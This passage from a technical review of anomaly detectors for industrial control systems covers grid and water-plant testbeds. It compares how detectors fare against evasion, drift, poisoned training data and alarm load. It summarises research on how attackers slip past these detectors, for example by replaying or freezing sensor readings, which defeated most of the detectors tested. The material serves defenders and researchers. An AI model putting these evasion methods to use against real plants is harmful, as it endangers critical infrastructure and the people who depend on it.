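The last attacker did by far the most damage. Network traffic features had raised the forest's score on ordinary attacks, but they also gave this attacker more inputs to manipulate. The result is a worst case, because these attackers edit the forest's inputs directly, whether or not a real grid could produce the edited values. A real attacker could influence the traffic features only indirectly.

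A second experiment, by Hoque and colleagues, limited the attacker to physically possible readings. Using a linear model of the 14-bus grid, they trained a forest on labelled examples to recognise false data injection consistent with that model. The attacker knew the model, could make only consistent changes, and could check each one against the forest. The forest's macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33. The dataset had equal numbers of normal and attacked snapshots, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also score 0.33.

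In a variant where some lines had no meters, the forest detected 26% of the attacks. Retraining it on physically possible evasions raised this to 53%, but its macro-F1 on data without evasion fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Hoque and colleagues don't report the detection rate before evasion in this variant, so the drop caused by evasion is unknown.

Because the injections in this experiment are consistent, every one of them also evades a residual test. Running the residual test and the forest together under the "any" rule would therefore have caught little more than the forest did alone.

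### Does an evasion of one detector pass another?

Altered readings that evade one detector mostly evade others of the same family. Erba and colleagues altered BATADAL readings without access to any detector, then tested them on a recurrent network and a convolutional network as well as the autoencoder. The recurrent and convolutional networks had caught 63% and 67% of attacked readings before concealment, and both caught far fewer afterwards. The recurrent network did worse than the autoencoder. All three networks flag the same kind of error, so combining them gives little protection against this attacker.

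Small differences between detectors can still expose attacks. Zizzo and colleagues trained a second copy of their network, with the same design and the same kind of data, and tested it on the attacks that had passed the first. The copy caught 5 of the 23 attacks from the 12-sensor test and 12 of the 27 from the test with pumps and valves. Many of the altered readings had stayed only just below the original thresholds.

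Evasion seems to transfer less well from neural networks to trees. In Hoque and colleagues' results, changes designed against a neural network harmed the forest's performance no more than random changes did. This supports mixing detector families only if the attacker can't test against the forest. An attacker who could do so lowered the forest's score from 0.80 to 0.67. Keeping a detector secret may not prevent this, since researchers reported in November 2026 that an attacker can imitate a grid detector from its past outputs.

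*No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) provides the widest comparison across detector families. Its attacker has a recording of normal operation and can rewrite the readings sent to the detector, but does not know the plant's physics or the alarm thresholds. The false readings are crude enough for a person to notice. The next table gives the share of attacked readings detected when the attacker could change every reading the detector used.

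| Detector | Data | No concealment | Random noise | Frozen readings | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD, which learns a signal's usual pattern | One SWaT tank level | 63% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Learned rules about the plant | BATADAL, all signals | 47% | 49% | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| Forecast with CUSUM | One BATADAL pressure | 28% | 31% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Support vector machine that compares all readings with those 100 steps later | Simulated SWaT, three sensors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

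The detectors ran on different data, so no single set of false readings carried over from one to the next, but the same kinds of attack did. Frozen readings defeated three very different detectors, including a form of residual test. Random noise defeated PASAD but at first raised slightly more alarms than before on the next two detectors. After the team tuned the noise, those two detectors caught at most 5%.

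The learned rules failed even when the attacker controlled only 4 of BATADAL's 43 signals, with detection at 1.4%. Erba and Tippenhauer explain that many rules apply only when something in the plant changes. If nothing appears to change, the detector has little left to check. (They had to rebuild this detector from its published description and could not reproduce its original results on SWaT and WADI.)

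Adding Steadytime as a simple extra layer would probably help here, because it looks for frozen readings like these. It caught fewer than half of the recorded SWaT attacks, so an operator who chose layers by their scores on recorded attacks might have left it out. An attacker who knew about it could switch to replay, which Steadytime would not detect.

### Why two separate checks can miss what one joint check catches

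The support vector machine failed only when the attacker replayed all its readings. It caught 96% of the attacked readings when the attacker replayed one of its three sensors, and 77% when the attacker replayed two.

To find out why, Erba and Tippenhauer trained reduced versions of the detector. One used all the sensors at a single moment, and others compared one sensor's value with its value 100 steps later. When the attacker froze every reading at its normal median, detection fell to zero for both kinds. Combining them under the "any" rule would therefore also have detected nothing, but the full detector caught every attacked reading.

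For example, a half-full tank with an open inlet and a stopped outlet pump is normal at any one moment. A level that stays constant for 100 seconds is also normal if the inlet is shut. But the level can't stay constant while the inlet is open and the outlet pump is stopped, because the water flowing in must raise it. A detector must compare readings across both sensors and time to notice this.

This limits layering, because an operator who combines a detector for relations between sensors with one for changes over time still has no detector for relations that unfold over time. The training method doesn't seem to explain the difference, since a version trained only on normal data was also resistant.

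No detector in these experiments handled an attack that replayed all of its inputs. Any detector trained on similar data would accept the replayed values as normal, except perhaps at the start and end of the replay, where the values may jump. The best defence is again a protected reading, because it can contradict the replayed values.

### Retraining and varying the detectors

In Hoque and colleagues' tests, retraining the detector on attacks that had evaded it restored only part of the lost detection performance. Such retraining also requires examples of attacks. Erba and colleagues point out that the usual form of this defence doesn't apply to an autoencoder, which learns from normal data alone.

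In *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) generate the missing examples automatically with a system called Evo-Defender. It searches for varied ways to push a process into an unsafe state, updates the detector with the cases the detector got wrong, and repeats. The simulated attacker can change commands, readings and settings. On a simulated chemical plant, the final detector caught 89 of 103 test attacks. On a robotic arm, it caught 38 of 44, nearly three times as many as the best alternative. These results are good evidence that generated attacks improve training, but weaker evidence about adaptive attackers, because the search, as described, aims to cause unsafe states rather than to evade the finished detector.

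Random noise is another defence. Hoque and colleagues added it to the forest's inputs and took a majority vote over many noisy copies. Against the attacker who changed measurements after testing them on the forest, the macro-F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.80. But the forest then raised false alarms on 9.1% of normal half-second windows, or about one every five or six seconds of normal operation. Kravchik and Shabtai also found that random noise made their networks harder to evade, but didn't give a rate.

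An operator could also keep changing the detector so that an attacker can't prepare against a fixed target. Zizzo and colleagues trained a second network, which allows a rough estimate of the benefit. Switching to it after the attacker had prepared would have exposed 22% of the hidden attacks in one test and 44% in the other. Those attacks targeted only the first network, however, and an attacker who expected replacements could leave a wider margin below the thresholds, but would then have to alter more sensors or do less damage.

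RHAD, which reweights and replaces its detectors while it runs, applies the same idea to a whole ensemble, but its published gains don't show how well this works against an attacker who anticipates the changes. Hoque and colleagues list continually changing defences as future work.

### The full stack remains untested

No study appears to have tested a detector that combines a residual test, an autoencoder and an isolation forest against an attacker who knows all three. None of the experiments in this section attacks an isolation forest, even on its own.

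The false grid readings that Xiao and Weng simulated already passed two of the layers, and an isolation forest would probably miss them too if the attacker's goal lay within the ordinary range of demand. In a water plant, the forest might help more when the attacker controls only a few sensors, because the attacker could not hide a rare value on one of the others.

A useful experiment would fix the combined false-alarm rate and let the attacker try to evade all three detectors at once. It would then compare the combination with the best single detector, measuring how many sensors the attacker must control and how long the attack takes to cause the same physical damage. Combining the detectors could substantially increase both, even if the detection rate stayed at zero.

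## Evidence on drift, contaminated training data and alarm load

A false-alarm rate describes only the data it was measured on. Pumps wear, operators change setpoints and demand shifts with the seasons, so a threshold fitted to last year's normal operation may flag normal readings this year. Layering gives little protection if every layer was fitted to the same outdated data, because the layers can all raise false alarms together.

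### When a 1% threshold flags 80% of normal readings

Shi and colleagues measured this effect for five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD and NSIBF use neural networks, while GeCo derives a model of the process from normal data. They reduced each detector's residuals to a single distance, similar to the z_k used with a Kalman filter, and set a threshold that 1% of the normal training data exceeded. At that threshold, the four neural detectors flagged between 78.3% and 80.3% of the normal readings in the SWaT test recording, while GeCo flagged only 1.3%.

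Requiring at least two of the four neural detectors to agree before raising an alarm would not have helped. If the detectors had kept their 1% false alarm rates and raised false alarms independently, two or more would have agreed on about 0.06% of normal readings. At the measured rates, they raised a combined average of 3.2 alarms per normal reading. If they all scored the same readings, two or more must have agreed on at least 72% of them, however the alarms overlapped.

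GDN and NSIBF still usually scored attacked readings higher than normal ones (AUC 0.81 and 0.84), so drift had mainly made their thresholds unsuitable. On WADI, drift had also made the scores worse at separating attacked readings from normal ones. GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.58 there, and refitting the normal reference to recent data raised them by 0.20 to 0.34.

Refitting should be selective, however. Shi and colleagues devised a check that needs no attack labels. It takes the median score in each hour, then the median of those hourly values, and compares the result with the score expected in normal operation. If the ratio is below 3, the operator keeps the old reference; if it is above 10, the operator considers an update. The next table shows results averaged over the fifteen detector-dataset pairs. The last column leaves out GDN, whose results the team used to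 choose the limits of 3 and 10.

| Policy | Mean AUC, all 15 pairs | Mean AUC, 12 pairs without GDN |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Always update | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| Update where the check advises it | 0.809 | 0.805 |

The check indicated an update for seven pairs, and four of them improved when updated. The eight pairs for which it indicated no update all got worse when the team updated them anyway. GeCo's score on SWaT fell from 0.887 to 0.518, which is close to guessing. An operator with several layers would therefore have to decide whether to update each layer separately, since on the same WADI recording the check indicated updates for three detectors but not for two others.

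These gains are somewhat optimistic because the check used the whole test recording, which an operator has only afterwards. The check also worked poorly on a distillation plant that runs in short batches. Of the 17 recordings it flagged for an update there, results improved on 5 and got worse on 8.

Many evaluations shuffle the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which hides drift. Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest on electrical measurements and network traffic. Its F1 was 0.96 with shuffled data, but 0.88 when they trained it on earlier windows and tested it on later ones. Shuffling raised the scores of all five model families they tried, by 0.05 to 0.12. In the time-ordered test, the four nonlinear families differed by only 0.03.

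### How an update can absorb an attack

The simplest update that Shi and colleagues tested refits the reference every hour to a 12-hour window that ends an hour earlier. If an attack is under way, its readings enter the window and become part of what the detector treats as normal. The longest attack labelled in their SWaT data lasts ten hours (Goh and colleagues had described attacks of up to an hour). By the end of that attack, its readings fill about nine of the window's twelve hours.

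A threshold can fail much sooner. If an operator sets it at the 99th percentile of the last 12 hours of scores, the top 1% covers about seven minutes. Once the window contains more than seven minutes of high-scoring attack data, the threshold itself falls among the attack's scores.

To prevent this, the team added a guard that skips refitting the reference if more than 20% of the previous hour's readings look highly unusual. The guard can skip at most 24 hourly updates in a row, so that a permanent change in the plant doesn't block updating forever. The next table compares three approaches on SWaT. Each cell gives the share of attacked readings caught, then the share of normal readings flagged.

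| Detector | Old reference, old threshold | Old reference, threshold from the recent window | Guarded updates of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93% / 80% | 16% / 10% | 35% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 95% / 79% | 20% / 2.0% | 71% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93% / 78% | 1% / 2.2% | 7% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94% / 80% | 71% / 3.3% | 40% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 69% / 1.3% | 16% / 0.7% | 5% / 1.2% |

FuSAGNet did best with guarded updates, NSIBF with only a new threshold, and GeCo with no change. Using any single treatment for all the layers would have badly degraded at least one of them. Even with the best treatment for each, an "any" rule over these three could flag up to 6% of normal readings, or nearly half an hour of an eight-hour shift. Choosing the best treatments also required attack labels, which a plant seldom has.

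The guard reacts to alarms, so it offers little protection against an attack that raises few of them. During a slow ramp, for example, each refit can move the reference a little further along with the false readings. The SWaT attacks did not target the updates, so the figures in the table probably understate this risk. In a related field, *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a malware detector that got worse as it retrained on its own unverified labels. Having an engineer approve updates only when maintenance records explain the change would remove some of the risk.

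Lower prediction error on normal data does not reliably show that an update improved detection. Shi and colleagues trained GDN further on HAI and reduced its error on normal data by 27%. When they also refitted the reference, the share of attacked readings caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 67% to 50%. With the old reference, the same retrained model caught 72%.

### Attacks in the training data

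The original training record can contain attacks too. Someone may mislabel an attack period, align event times wrongly or merge the wrong files, and an intruder may alter the historian. Ozbek and colleagues contaminated the SWaT training data to see how much performance eleven detectors would lose. They added randomly chosen attacked readings, added the attacked readings closest to the average normal state, or added mild noise to some normal readings. The amounts were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the normal training data.

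The next table shows six of the detectors. Local outlier factor compares the density of readings around a given reading with the density around its neighbours. The recurrent autoencoder's figures are for 30-row windows, while the others are for single readings.

| Detector | F1, clean data | Misses, clean data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
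| Single-row autoencoder | 0.87 | 20% | 0.30 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

Attack readings in the training data affected isolation forests and autoencoders differently. The forest started as one of the weakest detectors but did not get worse. The single-row autoencoder declined gradually, and with 10% random attack readings its F1 was about 0.57, well below the forest's. The recurrent autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.44 with only 1% attack readings, or about 46 minutes of data. Added noise, tested at only one strength, hardly affected any detector.

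A likely reason is that training an autoencoder reduces its error on every row it receives, including the attacked ones. PCA does the same but has less freedom to fit them. An isolation forest only scores rows by how rare they are. At the 10% level, a tree's sample of 256 rows contains about 23 attacked rows, and if these come from many different attacks, each kind remains rare.

The 10% contamination level used about 72% of the attacked readings available for training, and the random split put neighbouring seconds into both the training and test sets. This made the test harsh, because the single-row detectors had learned near copies of the test attacks as normal. Contamination by one old attack might impair detection of a new one much less.

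Ozbek and colleagues made the test easier by choosing every threshold on clean data with labelled attacks. A plant without such data would have to set the threshold from the same contaminated record used for training. If 1% of that record is attack data with high scores, a threshold at the 99.9th percentile would fall among the attack scores, even for an isolation forest. An isolation forest is therefore a reasonable hedge against contaminated training data only if the threshold comes from cleaner data. The researchers tested the detectors separately, so their results don't show how much performance a combination would retain.

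### False alarms per shift

The next table converts false-alarm rates into the expected number of flagged readings or windows in an eight-hour shift of normal operation.

| One decision every | Decisions per shift | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 28,800 | 288 | 29 | 2.9 |
| 30 seconds | 960 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

These are upper limits on the number of separate alarms, since an operator sees consecutive flagged readings as one alarm. The 0.1% rate, with a decision every 30 seconds, gives about three false alarms a day. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, used this as a load that a control room might accept, but left the decision to each site.

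If a plant runs three such detectors under the "any" rule without changing their thresholds, the operator gets up to three false alarms a shift. At 20 minutes each, checking them takes up to an hour. Over a year, there would be up to about 3,150 false alarms, and only one real alarm if the plant suffered one detectable attack. Stricter thresholds would bring the load back to that of one detector, but the plant would miss more attacks, as in the earlier arithmetic for fusion rules.

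Detectors with the same false-alarm rate can create different workloads because some make decisions more often than others. In Blakely's tests, a forecasting network that scored windows made one decision for every twenty made by a detector that scored each reading. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the network would raise about one false alarm a week, and the other detector about three a day. Engineers who combine detectors like these should convert each rate to alarms per shift before dividing the false-alarm allowance between them.

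Drift can greatly increase the alarm load. On SWaT, the share of readings flagged rose from 1% to 80%. With a decision every 30 seconds, that rise would increase the number of flagged readings from about 10 to 768 per eight-hour shift.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

An operator who receives an alarm has to find out which reading is wrong and whether the plant is in danger. Fung, Zeng and Bauer point out in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* that learned detectors don't identify the manipulated sensor or actuator. Attribution methods are meant to identify it by estimating how much each input contributed to an alarm.

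Different layers can give different answers about where an attack is. If an attacker falsifies a tank level, a residual test may show the largest normalised residual at the level sensor, while an autoencoder may spread its error over the level, the inflow and the pump. An isolation forest does not identify a sensor.

The fusion rule affects how hard it is to trace an alarm to its source. Under an "any" rule, where one detector is enough to raise an alarm, the operator can see which detector raised it. An average or a stacked model produces one score that may have no obvious physical meaning, so the system should also keep each detector's score and the sensors it ranked as most suspicious. Two layers flagging the same sensor would be useful evidence, but layers trained on the same data can both flag the wrong one.

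### Evidence from working plants

No published study appears to report how many attacks a layered detector missed, and how many false alarms it raised, over months of routine plant operation. The evidence comes mainly from tests on recorded plant data, experience with faults and data errors, and interviews.

Blakely compared a real sodium test facility, which has 143 data channels, with a simulated chemical plant. Software added the same types of disturbance to normal recordings from both and kept the disturbed readings within each channel's permitted range. Blakely then ran eleven detectors on these recordings. The classical ones were PCA, an isolation forest, a distance test and a detector of sudden changes, and the neural ones were an autoencoder and a forecasting network. The next table gives the share of disturbed readings caught by the best classical detector and the best neural detector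 at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

| Disturbance | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Small changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Related channels moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
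| Loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Replay | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift with gaps | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The neural detectors performed worse on the real plant than on the simulator, so the simulator results would have misled the plant's operator. Blakely does not attribute the drop to simulation alone, because the two processes also differ in other ways. These figures also do not show the effect of drift, because the test periods fell within the training period.

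The same experiment gives some support for layering. The sudden-change detector tended to score sensors frozen at a false value as less anomalous than normal data (AUC about 0.44), while PCA separated the two perfectly and the autoencoder reached 0.97. Blakely concludes that a few classical detectors are enough only if they don't all measure the same kind of quantity. However, no combination of the tested detectors would have caught the replay at this false-alarm rate.

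The French electricity producer EDF uses a combined detector, TAMIS, daily to find anomalies in production forecasts rather than attacks. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes how TAMIS weights two detectors using labelled examples. The next table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, on three sets of EDF data.

| Data | Best single detector | Plain average of detectors | TAMIS |
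|---|---|---|---|
| JO | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Hydraulic | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Thermal | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.56 |

The plain average did far worse than the best single detector on all three. The learned weights beat the best detector on two and scored just below it on the third. They also helped when conditions changed. After training on the JO data, TAMIS lost about 34% of its score on the thermal data, while one of its two detectors, used alone, lost 53%.

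Before TAMIS, the main difficulty at EDF was the number of alarms. TAMIS now sends experts a short daily list of the highest-ranked cases, and they report that this makes checking more efficient. Most of the remaining false positives come from conditions unlike those in the training data. A daily list suits forecasts, but it is too slow for urgent problems such as an overflowing tank.

In a separate study of EDF data, *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026), many of the models also raised false alarms for the same harmless events, two of which were scheduled reactor shutdowns. The paper treats agreement between models as a good sign that something physical has happened. That seems right, but a vote among the models would still raise an alarm for every planned shutdown, and access to the maintenance schedule would help more than another detector.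 EDF has not deployed any of the methods in that study.

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* and found that AI-based detectors are not in common use, partly because plants collect limited data and staff have little trust in vendors' technology. Practitioners often struggled more with diagnosing alarms than with detecting anomalies, so another detector may add to the diagnostic work they already find hard. Three interviewees in *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024) had come to ignore emails about possible anomalies because of false positives.

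Missing data limits what any layer can detect. Residual tests and autoencoders need readings from controllers and field devices, where monitoring is much weaker than at higher levels, according to a 2025 survey quoted in the course description for SANS's *SEC595*. The survey also found that only about one in eight organisations can see every stage of an attack on their control systems.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the FBI found attackers had manipulated data on operators' displays. The attackers, a group believed to be linked to Iran, have attacked controllers in US water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026.

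*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote with agencies from several other countries, addresses drift and alarm load, but for AI in industrial systems generally. It warns that changes to a process can make a model less accurate, and that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors. The agencies advise owners to consider first whether an established tool would do the job, and to compare the expected number of false positives with how often real events occur. They also recommend training staff to check a model's output against other sensors or their own senses, and setting a level of performance below which the plant returns to systems without AI. They leave open whether current methods for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use.
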